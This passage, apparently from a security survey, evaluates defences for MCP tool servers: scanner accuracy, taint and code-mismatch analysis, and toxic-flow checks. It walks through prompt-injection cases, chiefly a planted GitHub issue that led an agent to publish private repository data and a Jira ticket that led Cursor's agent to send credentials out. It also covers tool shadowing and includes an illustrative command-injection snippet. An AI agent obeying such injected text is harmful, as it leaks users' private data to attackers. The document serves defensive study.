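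The 16.3% false positive rate is also hard to interpret. The 1,140 other sessions included some with a tampered server whose payload did not fire. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned definition in one of them, the study counted it as a false alarm. The rate for clean servers may therefore be lower. Many sessions also shared a server, so a single harmless phrase could cause several false alarms.

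The researchers also left the language-model analysis off, so their result fairly measures Cisco's pattern rules against a mixture of text and code attacks, but not the whole product. The paper's own detectors did much better, but they observe the running program, so they work only after the server has started.

Two other studies tested pattern rules on attacks that were all in the text or in tool results. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Cisco's rules to 142 tool descriptions. The rules caught ten of the 48 malicious descriptions (20.8% recall) and flagged six of the 94 harmless ones (a 6.4% false positive rate). This is clearly better than chance, but the rules still missed about four in five attacks.

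Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner with three checks: instruction-like patterns, encoded content, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). The pattern check by itself caught all 20 attacks and raised only six of the false alarms, so removing the other two checks would have avoided three false alarms without missing any more attacks. The attacks that the scanner missed either had their text outside the description or used phrasing that the patterns didn't cover.

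Six of the nine harmless descriptions that the scanner flagged mentioned another tool from the same server, for example to say which one to use instead. This advice is useful to a model, but it has the same form as an attack, and the pattern alone doesn't show whether the advice serves the user.

### Trained classifiers and a perfect score

A trained classifier learns its criteria from examples that people have labelled malicious or harmless. Mattsson and colleagues used 485 malicious descriptions from MCPTox and collected harmless ones from GitHub, mostly from well-known developers such as Microsoft and Amazon, for a total of 1,440. They trained three types of model, and all three correctly classified the 142 descriptions set aside for testing.

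The classifiers' accuracy probably owes more to easy data than to the classifiers themselves. One of the three uses only word frequencies and a linear boundary between the two classes, and it was as accurate as the neural networks. The authors suggest that the task may be "relatively trivial".

All the malicious text came from one benchmark, MCPTox, where it was written from three templates with the help of language models, while the harmless text came from published software. A classifier can therefore score 100% by learning to distinguish the style of MCPTox from that of professional documentation. Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because both sets contain the same two styles. Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that their models may struggle with attacks that differ substantially from MCPTox. It would be more informative to train the models on one collection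 of attacks and test them on another, such as the 45 from Shaikh and Montaruli.

The trained models relied heavily on words that express obligation. Harmless tool descriptions also use these words, for example when a date must be in a certain format. The test included only 94 harmless descriptions, so even with no errors on them, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. A third of the test descriptions were malicious, far more than anyone has found in practice. The census of the public registry, for instance, found no overt poisoning.

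Another problem is that the study's working version intercepts each tool call and checks only the description of the tool the model selected. In a successful MCPTox attack, the model never calls the poisoned tool, so the program would check the trusted tool's description and let the call through. A classifier has to examine every definition when the client receives it, even if the agent never uses the tool.

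### Language models as judges, and layered scanners

A scanner can also ask a language model whether the definition contains signs of manipulation. The model returns a verdict, often with a reason. It can detect a demand in unfamiliar wording, which pattern rules can't, but it costs more and its verdicts may vary. Because the model also reads the hostile text, prompt injection can target it too.

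The same model can catch far more poisoned tools in one scanner than in another. Li and colleagues used o1-mini as the judge in two detection systems and ran both on MCPTox's hand-written definitions. It flagged 17.2% of the poisoned tools in AI-Infra-Guard, a security platform from the Chinese company Tencent, and 77.4% in a system the paper calls Oracle. These rates fell to 1.0% and 31.4% on the automatically generated definitions, which the researchers had optimised against a different judge. Detection rates on known attacks are therefore a poor guide to how well a scanner would catch an attacker who can test against a detector in advance. The paper gives no false positive rates, so Oracle may also flag many harmless tools.

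Layered scanners try to work quickly while still analysing what the text means. *MCPGuard*, a survey of defences by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes a separate system called MCP-Guard. This system first applies pattern rules and stops if they find a threat. Otherwise, a neural network trained on MCP attacks examines what remains, and a language model helps decide uncertain cases.

Adding layers doesn't necessarily make a scanner more accurate, because the way the layers are combined limits which errors the later ones can correct. If the scanner rejects every definition that matches a pattern, later layers can catch attacks the patterns missed but can't undo false alarms. If later layers check only the definitions that the patterns flagged, they can remove false alarms but can't catch missed attacks.

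Invariant Labs' mcp-scan has become agent-scan, an open-source tool from the security company Snyk. King and colleagues describe it as a scanner of tool lists and descriptions. The 2025 survey described more functions in the earlier mcp-scan, including checks of the client's configuration files and monitoring of live traffic for injections and unauthorised changes to tools. A company that uses such a product should check which of these functions it has enabled, because scanning at installation and monitoring during use cover different attacks.

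| Test | Method | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Cisco's pattern rules | 15.9% of 731 sessions | 16.3% of 1,140 sessions, some with tampered servers |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Cisco's pattern rules | 20.8% of 48 descriptions | 6.4% of 94 descriptions |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Patterns, encoding and length | 44.4% of 45 attacks | 7.2% of 125 descriptions |
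| Mattsson and colleagues | Three trained classifiers | 100% of 48 descriptions | 0% of 94 descriptions |
| Li and colleagues | o1-mini as judge, two systems | 17.2% and 77.4% of hand-written poisoned tools | Not given |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their attacks and units differ. No two studies tested different methods on the same independent collection of attacks and harmless servers.

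### What an alarm is worth

Even a scanner with good figures can produce mostly false alarms if malicious servers are rare. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on how common malicious servers are:

precision = (recall × malicious share) ÷ (recall × malicious share + false positive rate × harmless share)

Suppose one server in 1,000 is malicious and a scanner has the same 44.4% recall and 7.2% false positive rate as Shaikh and Montaruli's. Among 100,000 servers, 100 are malicious, and the scanner catches about 44 of them. It also flags about 7,193 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 0.6% of the roughly 7,237 alarms are correct, so an analyst would have to investigate about 163 alarms, on average, to find one malicious server.

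| Recall | False positive rate | Malicious servers caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 16.3% | 16 | 16,284 | 0.1% |
| 44.4% | 7.2% | 44 | 7,193 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The first row uses the figures for Cisco's rules, and its share of correct alarms equals the share of malicious servers in the population. The last two rows are hypothetical and show that the false positive rate matters much more than recall here. Raising recall from 44.4% to 100% at a false positive rate of 7.2% would lift the share of correct alarms to only 1.4%.

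The second row also overstates the scanner's precision, because the study measured false alarms per description and a server usually has several tools. If each harmless description had an independent 7.2% chance of triggering an alarm, a harmless server with ten tools would have a 53% chance of being flagged, and only about one flagged server in 1,200 would be malicious. But descriptions on the same server resemble each other, so false alarms probably cluster, and the true figure lies between this one and the one in the second row.

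Nobody knows whether one in 1,000 servers is malicious. If malicious servers are rarer than that, the share of correct alarms falls almost in proportion. The share is higher among servers that a reviewer already has reason to suspect, such as those with an unknown publisher or a name that imitates a popular server, so a scanner is more useful on these servers than on a whole registry.

Low precision also matters less on a small scale. A company that approves 30 servers with 12 tools each has 360 descriptions to check. At a false positive rate of 7.2%, it would get about 26 false alarms, which one person could read through in an afternoon. A registry with more than 20,000 servers would get too many for one person to review. Low precision is also a problem for a client that shows warnings to every user, because people who see hundreds of false warnings will stop reading them.

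If one server in 1,000 is malicious, a scanner with 90% recall needs a false positive rate below 0.1% for about half of its alarms to be correct. To demonstrate such a rate with reasonable confidence, a study would have to scan roughly 3,000 independent harmless servers without a false alarm. The largest set of known harmless descriptions in the tests above contains 125 descriptions from ten servers.

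Passing a scan is also weak evidence that a server is safe. In the worked example, a server that passes has about a one in 1,700 chance of being malicious, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan.

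## What does analysis of a server's code find that its description does not show?

Nothing in MCP ensures that a tool's description matches its code, so a description can pass every text scanner and still reveal little about the tool. The code may do more than described, or something else entirely, and comparing it with the description can expose the difference. The code may also do exactly what is described but handle input so carelessly that an outsider can take control. Tracing data through the code can expose this flaw.

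### When code and description disagree

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,214 servers written in Python for mismatches between tools' definitions and their code. It counts a tool as inconsistent if its code does something other than what the definition leads a reader to expect, or if running the tool has effects that the definition leaves out, such as changing files, using a lot of disk space or sending data elsewhere.

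According to its description, one tool converted a local PDF file to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another, a simple echo tool, added a secret key from the server's environment to every reply. A trading tool's description stated that the user would confirm each order, but its code sent orders straight to the exchange. None of these descriptions needs to contain an instruction to the model, so a scanner that looks for manipulative text would not detect the problem.

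The researchers' program, DCIChecker, begins at the function that handles a tool's calls. It follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as web requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this code with the tool's definition twice, once to judge whether the two are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers differ, the model receives a third prompt to weigh both explanations and decide.

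The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 400 hand-labelled tools, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but 21% of the alarms were false. The full procedure found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 96% of its alarms were correct.

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%) for mismatches between their descriptions and code, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. It could not check 2,170 tools because they had no description, so it flagged 11.2% of those it could check. Many of the mismatches would disappoint users rather than harm them, such as the 35% in which the description included features that the code lacked. About a quarter of the mismatches, or some 470 tools, involved undisclosed side effects.

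The 97.5% recall is too high for the collection as a whole. The labelled sample consisted of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and five of the passed tools were in fact inconsistent. But DCIChecker passed about 15,100 tools in total. At the same rate, it would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools, which would put its recall near 83% and the true share of inconsistent tools near 13%. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

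### Following data through one tool

Most reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers come from careless handling of input. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 53 of them and classed 81% as "taint-style", meaning that untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. They also examined 1,856 tool descriptions from 100 servers and found that only 7% mentioned any security restriction.

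Taint analysis looks for these faults by marking data as tainted where it enters the program, called a source, and tracking whether it can reach a place where it can do harm, called a sink. Static taint analysis does this without running the code.

Suppose a server has a tool whose description is "Returns the official weather bulletin for a city". Its code, invented for this example, might look like this:

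```python
def city_bulletin(args):
    city = args["city"]                        # line 1
    if len(city) > 60: return "Name too long"  # line 2
    return fetch_bulletin(city)                # line 3

def fetch_bulletin(name):
    command = "bulletin-tool --city " + name   # line 4
    text = run_in_shell(command)               # line 5
    return text                                # line 6
```

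The model writes the city argument, so line 1 is a source. The value is normally a name such as "Oslo", but the model may have taken it from an email or web page that an attacker wrote. Line 2 limits the value's length but not its characters, so it remains tainted. Line 3 passes it to a second function under a new name, and line 4 joins it to a command. Line 5 is the sink, where a shell (the program that interprets typed commands) runs the result. Shells give some punctuation a special meaning, so a crafted city name could add the attacker's command. The tool's description is accurate even though the code has this flaw.

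The usual fix is to run the bulletin program directly and pass the city as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets the text. File paths, database queries and web addresses need similar care. A tainted path can lead outside the permitted folder, and a tainted query can return or delete the wrong records. A tainted address can make the server contact internal systems that the attacker can't reach, a fault called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

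Data also flows the other way. The bulletin comes from an outside website, so line 5 is a source as well. Line 6 returns the text to line 3, which passes it to the client and then the model. Anyone who can edit that website can therefore put text in the model's context. This flow is harder to judge than the first because the tool's purpose is to return outside text, so a programmer can't simply remove it as they could remove the shell from line 5.

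### What static analysis finds in real servers

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, an analyser that follows data in both directions. General-purpose analysers support the ways common web frameworks receive requests, but they often fail to identify which functions an MCP server offers as tools, because programmers can declare tools in many ways. In the samples examined, 54 of 100 Python servers and only 30 of 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers used the simplest form of declaration. MCP-BiFlow recognises many of the other forms. It uses a language model only for doubtful points, such as whether a check in the code stops an attack.

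MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities. The best of four existing tools, MCPScan, found 11, and the widely used analyser CodeQL found one with its standard rules. The test included no harmless code, so it gives no false positive rate.

The researchers then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 server repositories. It produced 549 groups of suspected flows in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of those servers, or about one in five. In their first pass, the reviewers rejected 216 groups. In 122 of those, the user's input didn't control where a request went, and in 53 the destination was fixed or came from the server's configuration. In another 21, a check in the code made the attack impossible. A second, stricter review rejected more. Some of the rejected flows may still be real faults that fell short of the standard for disclosure.

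All 118 confirmed paths ended in an operation on the server: 111 ran code or commands, five queried databases and two made web requests. In some of them, data coming back to the server also mattered. One server downloaded security reports from a website and executed part of the downloaded text as code. The user's argument only selected the report, so an analysis that followed only arguments could have missed the danger.

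### Running the suspected flow

A static alarm means that the code appears to contain a path from source to sink. It doesn't prove that harmful data can travel along that path. In the bulletin tool, adding a list of permitted cities between lines 1 and 3 would make line 5 safe, but an analyser that didn't account for the list would still raise an alarm.

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes such alarms by testing them. Its program first uses static analysis to find a suspected flow and the tool that contains it. It then starts the server with recording hooks on the dangerous functions and prompts a test agent to call that tool with a test value. If the value doesn't reach the sink, the program revises the prompt and tries again. With a list of permitted cities in place, no test value would reach the shell, and the program would report nothing.

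The researchers compared VIPER-MCP with two scanners on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 without.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers detected | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92.3%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 (36.2%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner, with a language model as judge | 35 (26.9%) | 32 (24.6%) |

MCPSafetyScanner sends agents to probe a server and write a report. It often reported ordinary abilities, such as reading files or starting processes, as evidence of a compromise. Cisco's scanner relied on tools' descriptions, so it flagged powerful but safe tools and missed faults that existed only in the code. King and colleagues had left that scanner's language model off, but even with the model on, it flagged harmless servers almost as often as vulnerable ones.

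VIPER-MCP's reported figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat. Of the 130 vulnerable servers, 67 were its own earlier discoveries. If it detected all of those again, it detected 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Zero false alarms on 130 harmless servers is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%. Servers were classed as harmless if two experts had found no exploitable taint-type fault, so some of the other scanners' alarms may have concerned real problems of a different kind.

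In a scan of 39,884 repositories, VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which produced a visible effect when the researchers triggered it. A full analysis took about 15 minutes per server on average, so analyzing the public registry's 21,643 servers would take one machine about 230 days. A registry operator could shorten this by using many machines. The results also depend on which language model plans the tests. With Claude Haiku 4.5, VIPER-MCP triggered faults in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers, because the model refused to write the necessary requests.

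### Watching a server from outside

Dynamic analysis, which observes a program as it runs, doesn't have to start from a suspected flow. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents a tool that performs static and dynamic analysis separately. The static part searches source code for keywords. The dynamic part runs the server in a sandbox, sends it test inputs, and records the commands, file accesses and network connections that pass through the operating system.

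One tool that combines static and dynamic analysis was tested on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. Its static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyze. The dynamic analysis flagged all nine, because the operating system records the same events whatever the language.

That perfect score is weak evidence because the test included no harmless servers. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their problems ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The dynamic part may have recorded only what most servers of this kind do when they run, in which case it would also flag harmless ones.

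Researchers can also test servers that are already in use. *Exposed by Design* confirmed 640 live servers on the internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. In one test, a server received a request to fetch an internal address of its cloud provider. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, a sign that the server had tried to reach the address. The audit found 68 reportable vulnerabilities.

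Of the 414 servers, 380 didn't use OAuth, a standard method of granting access to an account. Some of these used other credentials, such as API keys, so not all of them were open to everyone. In one measurement run, 106 of 464 confirmed servers let anyone call their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of those 464 servers were no longer reachable, so an audit of these servers goes out of date quickly.

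### What the registry census measured

Kraishan covered far more servers, searching the source code of 14,353 for 31 patterns in eight classes. The scanner read at most 40 files per repository. It reported at least one problem in 15.2% of the scanned servers and a high-severity problem in 11.1%.

To check the scanner, one person labelled 414 items by hand: 42 findings from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which the scanner found nothing. The eighth class, tool poisoning, had no findings to label.

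| Class | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Caller's credential passed on to another service | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Network access without authentication | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Web request to an unchecked address | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
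| Command injection | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

Precision varies so widely because only some problems are visible on a single line. A pattern can detect a dependency that has no fixed version number. But a shell command is dangerous only if untrusted data can reach it, which a pattern can't establish. Kraishan therefore suggests that developers let findings in the high-precision classes block a release automatically, and use data-flow analysis to confirm findings such as command injection before a person looks at them.

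The last column is the share of flagged servers multiplied by the precision. Applying this correction to all the high-severity classes lowers the total from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for problems that the scanner missed. Kraishan considers those few, since only two of the 120 unflagged files contained one. But that 1.7% is a share of files rather than servers, and the census read almost 249,000 files. At that rate, about 4,000 files would contain a missed problem, nearly as many as the 4,719 findings that the scanner reported. Two files are a very small basis for such an estimate, but the true share of servers with a high-severity problem could be well above 7.6%.

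### What the zero for tool poisoning means

The scanner found no tool poisoning in the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates an upper bound of 0.027% on the share of poisoned servers, or about four servers. The registry therefore probably contained few openly poisoned definitions like those in published demonstrations, at least among servers with public code.

The bound doesn't cover poisoning in unfamiliar wording or hidden characters, or poisoning in definitions that a remote server sends but doesn't keep in its public source. It may also be too low for open poisoning, because the scanner looked for it in tool definitions extracted from source code, and only 4,238 repositories yielded any. For that number, the same formula gives a bound of 0.09%.

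Even this assumes that the patterns recognise every case, which couldn't be tested with the labels. If the patterns caught only 20.8% of cases, as Cisco's rules did in the study by Mattsson and colleagues, up to 0.4% of the servers, or about one in 230, could be poisoned.

*Exposed by Design* reports "tool poisoning" on 47 of 414 servers. This does not necessarily contradict the census, because the two studies examined different groups of servers and *Exposed by Design* uses a wider category. Its category includes tool definitions that change during a session without notice.

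### Why the published rates differ

| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Servers with a mismatch between description and code | 35% of 2,214 |
| Kraishan | Servers with a high-severity pattern, before and after correction | 11.1% and about 7.6% of 14,353 |
| *Exposed by Design* | Live servers with signs of command injection | 9.2% of 414 |
| Hou and colleagues | Servers with a manually confirmed vulnerable path | 0.6% of 15,452 |
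| Sun and colleagues | Previously unknown vulnerabilities with a visible effect | 106 in 39,884 repositories |

Each study's figures depend on which servers the researchers examined, what they counted as a problem and how much proof they required, so the differences don't mean that servers became safer or more dangerous from one study to the next. Even for command injection alone, the rate in the live audit is about 50 times Kraishan's corrected rate. The audit tested servers that were reachable over the internet and counted suspicious responses, whereas the census searched published code and discounted its false alarms.

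Correcting for a scanner's precision can change a ranking even within one study. In the census's raw output, command injection was more common than passing on a caller's credential, but after correction it was only a third as common. A raw prevalence figure from a scanner with unknown precision and recall therefore can't show whether one collection of servers is safer than another.

### What code analysis cannot reach

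None of these methods can analyze the closed code of a remote server. A 15-minute test may not trigger code that waits for a certain date or user. Static analysis can find such code if it is in the repository, but not if the server downloads it later. MCP-BiFlow can also fail to track functions that a server creates while it runs.

Dependencies are another gap. DCIChecker follows calls only within a project, so it could miss an undisclosed upload inside an outside library. If a dependency has no fixed version, the user may also install different code from what the reviewer checked. Language coverage is better but incomplete. MCP-BiFlow and VIPER-MCP analyze Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which together account for roughly 80% of servers, but DCIChecker analyzes only Python.

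Taint analysis of this kind is also better at finding mistakes than malice. Hou and colleagues assume that the server's author is honest and that outsiders supply the harmful data. If a malicious server reads a private key at startup and uploads it, no data flows from a model-supplied argument to a sink, so the analysis finds nothing. DCIChecker would probably miss the theft too, because it starts from the functions that handle tool calls. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose stated purpose is to run commands, because users expect them to do so. Such a tool may have no fault and still be dangerous in an agent that also reads untrusted text through another server.

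## How can tools that are safe one by one leak data together?

Taint analysis of a server follows data through that server's own code. When an agent reads an email through one server and posts it through another, the text passes between them through the model's context, so neither server's code contains the connection.

Approving tools one at a time has the same weakness. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* says that company access reviewers confirm each tool has a legitimate purpose but rarely check whether outside text could make an agent use several of them in sequence. Testers can examine the possible sequences in ordinary software because programmers fix them in advance, but an agent chooses its next tool as it works, based partly on what it has just read.

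A chain of permitted calls that together leak private data, or let untrusted text trigger a harmful action, is called a toxic flow.

### The three ingredients

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison argued that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Untrusted text is anything an attacker could have written, such as a web page, a support ticket or an email. The ways to send data out are harder to list. A tool that makes web requests can put stolen data in the address it requests, even if it is only loading an image, and a link can carry data in its address when the user clicks it.

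The attack needs all three, so removing any one of them stops it. But a single tool can supply more than one. An email tool, for instance, reads private messages and brings in text from anyone who knows the address.

Willison lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. They could do this because each controlled its own product. When users combine servers from several makers, no vendor controls the combination, so none can fix the leak.

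### The GitHub case of May 2025

The best-known example involves GitHub, a website where developers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, normally a bug report, on a public repository. Developers propose code changes through pull requests, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes a test with GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers created an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to the account and posted an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for an agent. To expose the agent to those instructions, the user only had to ask it to look at the open issues.

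| What the agent did | Why it had permission | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues on the public repository | They are public | The attacker's instructions entered the context |
| Read the private repositories | The account owns them | Private data entered the context |
| Opened a pull request on the public repository | The account owns it | The private data became public |

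The pull request revealed details of the user's private repositories, a plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call, so a user who read the last request carefully could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions.

The server worked as intended. Invariant Labs says the weakness is not in the server's code and that GitHub cannot fix it alone by patching the server. Willison notes that this one server supplied all three ingredients, so a reviewer could at least have spotted them by reviewing it alone. Invariant Labs reports a single demonstration on its researchers' own account, gives no success rate, and recommends its own products as protection. Newer models may also refuse such instructions more often.

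### When the ingredients come from different places

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) analyses an attack that would have been harder to spot, published by Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity Labs on 1 August 2025. The attack uses Jira, a system for tracking tasks and support requests. Some companies turn emails to their support address into Jira tickets, so a stranger can write one. When a developer asked the code editor Cursor to work on such a ticket, its agent read the ticket through the Jira server, searched local files for credentials, and sent them to the attacker in a web request.

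The Jira server supplied only the untrusted text. Cursor's built-in tools read the files and made the request, so a reviewer who looked only at the Jira server would have found just one of the three things the leak required.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a similar case called ContextCrush. A developer asked Cursor for coding help, and the agent fetched a poisoned entry from the documentation service Context7. The entry contained hidden instructions to read local files and copy their contents into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled.

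### Tool shadowing

None of the tool definitions in these cases were malicious, and the attacker's text came from tool results. In tool shadowing, by contrast, a malicious server puts the text in a tool definition to change how the agent uses another server's tool. For example, the definition of Invariant Labs' tool for adding numbers made the agent redirect emails it sent with another tool.

Shadowing is easier to catch in advance than a poisoned issue, because a reviewer can read a tool's definition before the agent runs, when the issue may not have been written yet. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists a code for shadowing, E002, which the company's scanner, mcp-scan, reports when a tool's description refers to a tool from another server.

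E002 covers only references to other servers' tools, which should avoid many false alarms, such as those Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner raised over harmless references to a server's own tools. However, a scanner needs a list of the user's connected servers to detect these references, and a registry that scans each server alone doesn't have one. A check for tool names would also miss a malicious description that gives rules for "sending email" without naming any tool.

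A shadowing attack can also supply a missing ingredient. An agent that reads private files and sends messages, but never reads outside text, has only two of the three. If the user adds a malicious server, its tool definitions bring untrusted text into the context, even if its only advertised function is adding numbers.

### Checking combinations before the agent runs

In July 2025, Snyk's research division, Invariant Labs (2025), released a preview of toxic flow analysis, an automated check in mcp-scan.

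The scanner first lists the tools by finding the user's servers in the clients' configuration files, connecting to each one and retrieving its tool definitions. According to Invariant Labs, it then shares the tool names and descriptions with the vendor for analysis. This may be a problem for a company whose internal tools are confidential. The first version covered only servers that the user had installed, so it would have missed the Jira attack. Snyk Labs later added an option, off by default, to include Cursor's built-in tools.

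Next, the scanner labels each tool. Snyk Labs says that it uses AI classifiers for this. A tool can have several labels.

| Label | What the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Return text that an attacker may have written | Fetch a web page |
| Private data | Give the agent access to private information | Read a file on the user's machine |
| Public sink | Send information to an attacker or make it public | Send a WhatsApp message |
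| Destructive | Cause damage that the user can't undo | Delete a file or send money |

The third step is to build a graph in which each tool is a point and an arrow from one tool to another means that the agent could call the second after the first. The scanner then searches the graph for dangerous paths. A path from untrusted content through private data to a public sink gets the code TF001, for a data leak. The code TF002, for a destructive flow, requires only a tool that returns untrusted content and a destructive tool, because the attacker doesn't have to get anything back.

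If one agent has all the tools in a single context, it can call any tool after any other, so the graph contains almost every possible arrow. Finding a data leak path then only requires checking that each of the three labels occurs at least once. The graph is more useful to a reviewer if something removes arrows, such as splitting the work between agents that share no data.

Finally, the analysis scores the paths it has found. Snyk says the score can reflect how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be, how much the tools can access and where the data could go. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) adds that the method can use data from agents already in operation. Snyk notes that the scanner's report names only the top three tools that could take part in a toxic flow unless the user asks for all of them. Removing just those three may leave other dangerous combinations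 in place. None of these descriptions gives error rates for the labels or the scores.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose each of an agent's 17 tools does only one of three things: five read untrusted text, eight read private data and four send data out. An attacker needs one tool of each kind, so 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 combinations could leak data. A user who approves the tools separately makes 17 decisions without reviewing any of these combinations.

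| Change to the set of tools | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| None | 160 |
| Remove one tool that reads private data | 140 |
| Remove one tool that reads untrusted text | 128 |
| Remove one tool that sends data | 120 |
| Remove all four tools that send data | 0 |
| Add one tool that sends data | 200 |

Removing a sender eliminates the most combinations because senders are the smallest group, and each one takes part in 40. The count helps a reviewer decide what to remove first, but it doesn't measure risk. Going from 160 combinations to 120 doesn't make the agent 25% safer, because an attacker needs only one that works, and the other three senders may serve just as well.

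A labelling mistake can be easy to overlook. If the scanner misses one of the four senders, the other three still trigger an alarm. Once the user removes those three, the alarm stops, even though the fourth sender still leaves 40 combinations. A clean result after a repair is therefore reliable only if the scanner recognised every sender.

### Inferring the labels from descriptions

The label for untrusted content can be hard to assign, because a tool's definition often doesn't make clear who wrote the text the tool returns. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can work this out from tool definitions alone. Reviewers sometimes have little else to examine. Of 18,770 servers in the official registry, 3,007 (16%) listed a remote address but no package or source repository.

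MCPSec, the researchers' program, first uses GPT-5.4 to infer which outside systems a server's tools probably use, including ones their definitions don't mention. Conventional code then assembles possible paths from those systems to the model's context and discards any that don't connect. GPT-5.4 rates each remaining path on how much of the original text would survive, how easily an attacker could write to the source, whether the tool's output can contain free text, and whether anything filters it.

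The test covered 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers, so the researchers could check MCPSec's predictions against code it had not been given. MCPSec flagged 143 tools, and the researchers assessed its attack scenario for each in three stages.

| Evidence | Result for the 143 flagged tools |
|---|---|
| Definitions only | 122 scenarios plausible |
| Source code as well | 105 plausible, 3 partly plausible, 35 implausible |
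| Running the tools with harmless inputs | 104 returned outside text, unchanged or altered; 20 returned only metadata; 19 returned no outside data |

Outside data reached the output of 96 of the 105 tools with plausible scenarios, but also 25 of the 35 with implausible ones, so the first figure is weaker confirmation than it looks. These 121 tools outnumber the 104 that returned outside text, so the counts must include some that returned only metadata. The share of flagged tools that returned outside text, 104 of 143 (73%), is a better measure of how many could pass on an attacker's instructions.

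The researchers also tested tools with actual attack text, inserting it in their own copies of the servers to avoid exposing anyone else. They confirmed that 95 tools could deliver such text to a model's context, whether or not a model would obey it. MCPSec had flagged 94 of those tools, a recall of 98.9%.

That recall is less impressive given that MCPSec flagged 81% of the 177 tools. With two other language models it caught all 95 confirmed cases, but flagged 154 and 164 tools. The study doesn't measure precision because nobody showed that the other 82 tools were safe, but the confirmed cases put it at 66% or more for MCPSec with GPT-5.4. A simpler agent using the same model flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95, so its precision was at least 83%. A reviewer with little time might prefer the shorter list, even though it misses 14 confirmed cases.

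Twelve of those 14 were on collaboration platforms such as GitHub. The simpler agent treated operations like merging a pull request or looking up a user's profile as trusted, although other people write the pull request's title and the profile's biography. Anyone labelling tools by hand could easily make the same mistake, so it helps to ask who can write each field that a tool returns.

Few servers reduce the danger by filtering outside content. According to Zhang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 flagged tools did not sanitise it at all, and only six had an effective defence. Other tools were harmless because they returned only an identifier, a count or a status code. Zhang and colleagues recommend that servers deliberately limit their output in this way whenever a task doesn't need the full text.

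MCPSec analyzes each tool separately. It can supply the untrusted-content label, but another method has to identify the tools that read private data or send data out.

### What if nearly every useful agent fails the check?

An agent that can't read outside text, see private data or send anything isn't much use for office work or programming. The security company Noma reported in 2026 that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally could also read outside text and see private data. This is a vendor's figure, and Help Net Security reports that it comes from an analysis of hundreds of popular servers and skills (sets of written instructions for agents). If it is roughly right, connecting a single server that can send data gives an agent all three abilities about half the time. In the other cases, adding a second server may be enough to supply what is missing.

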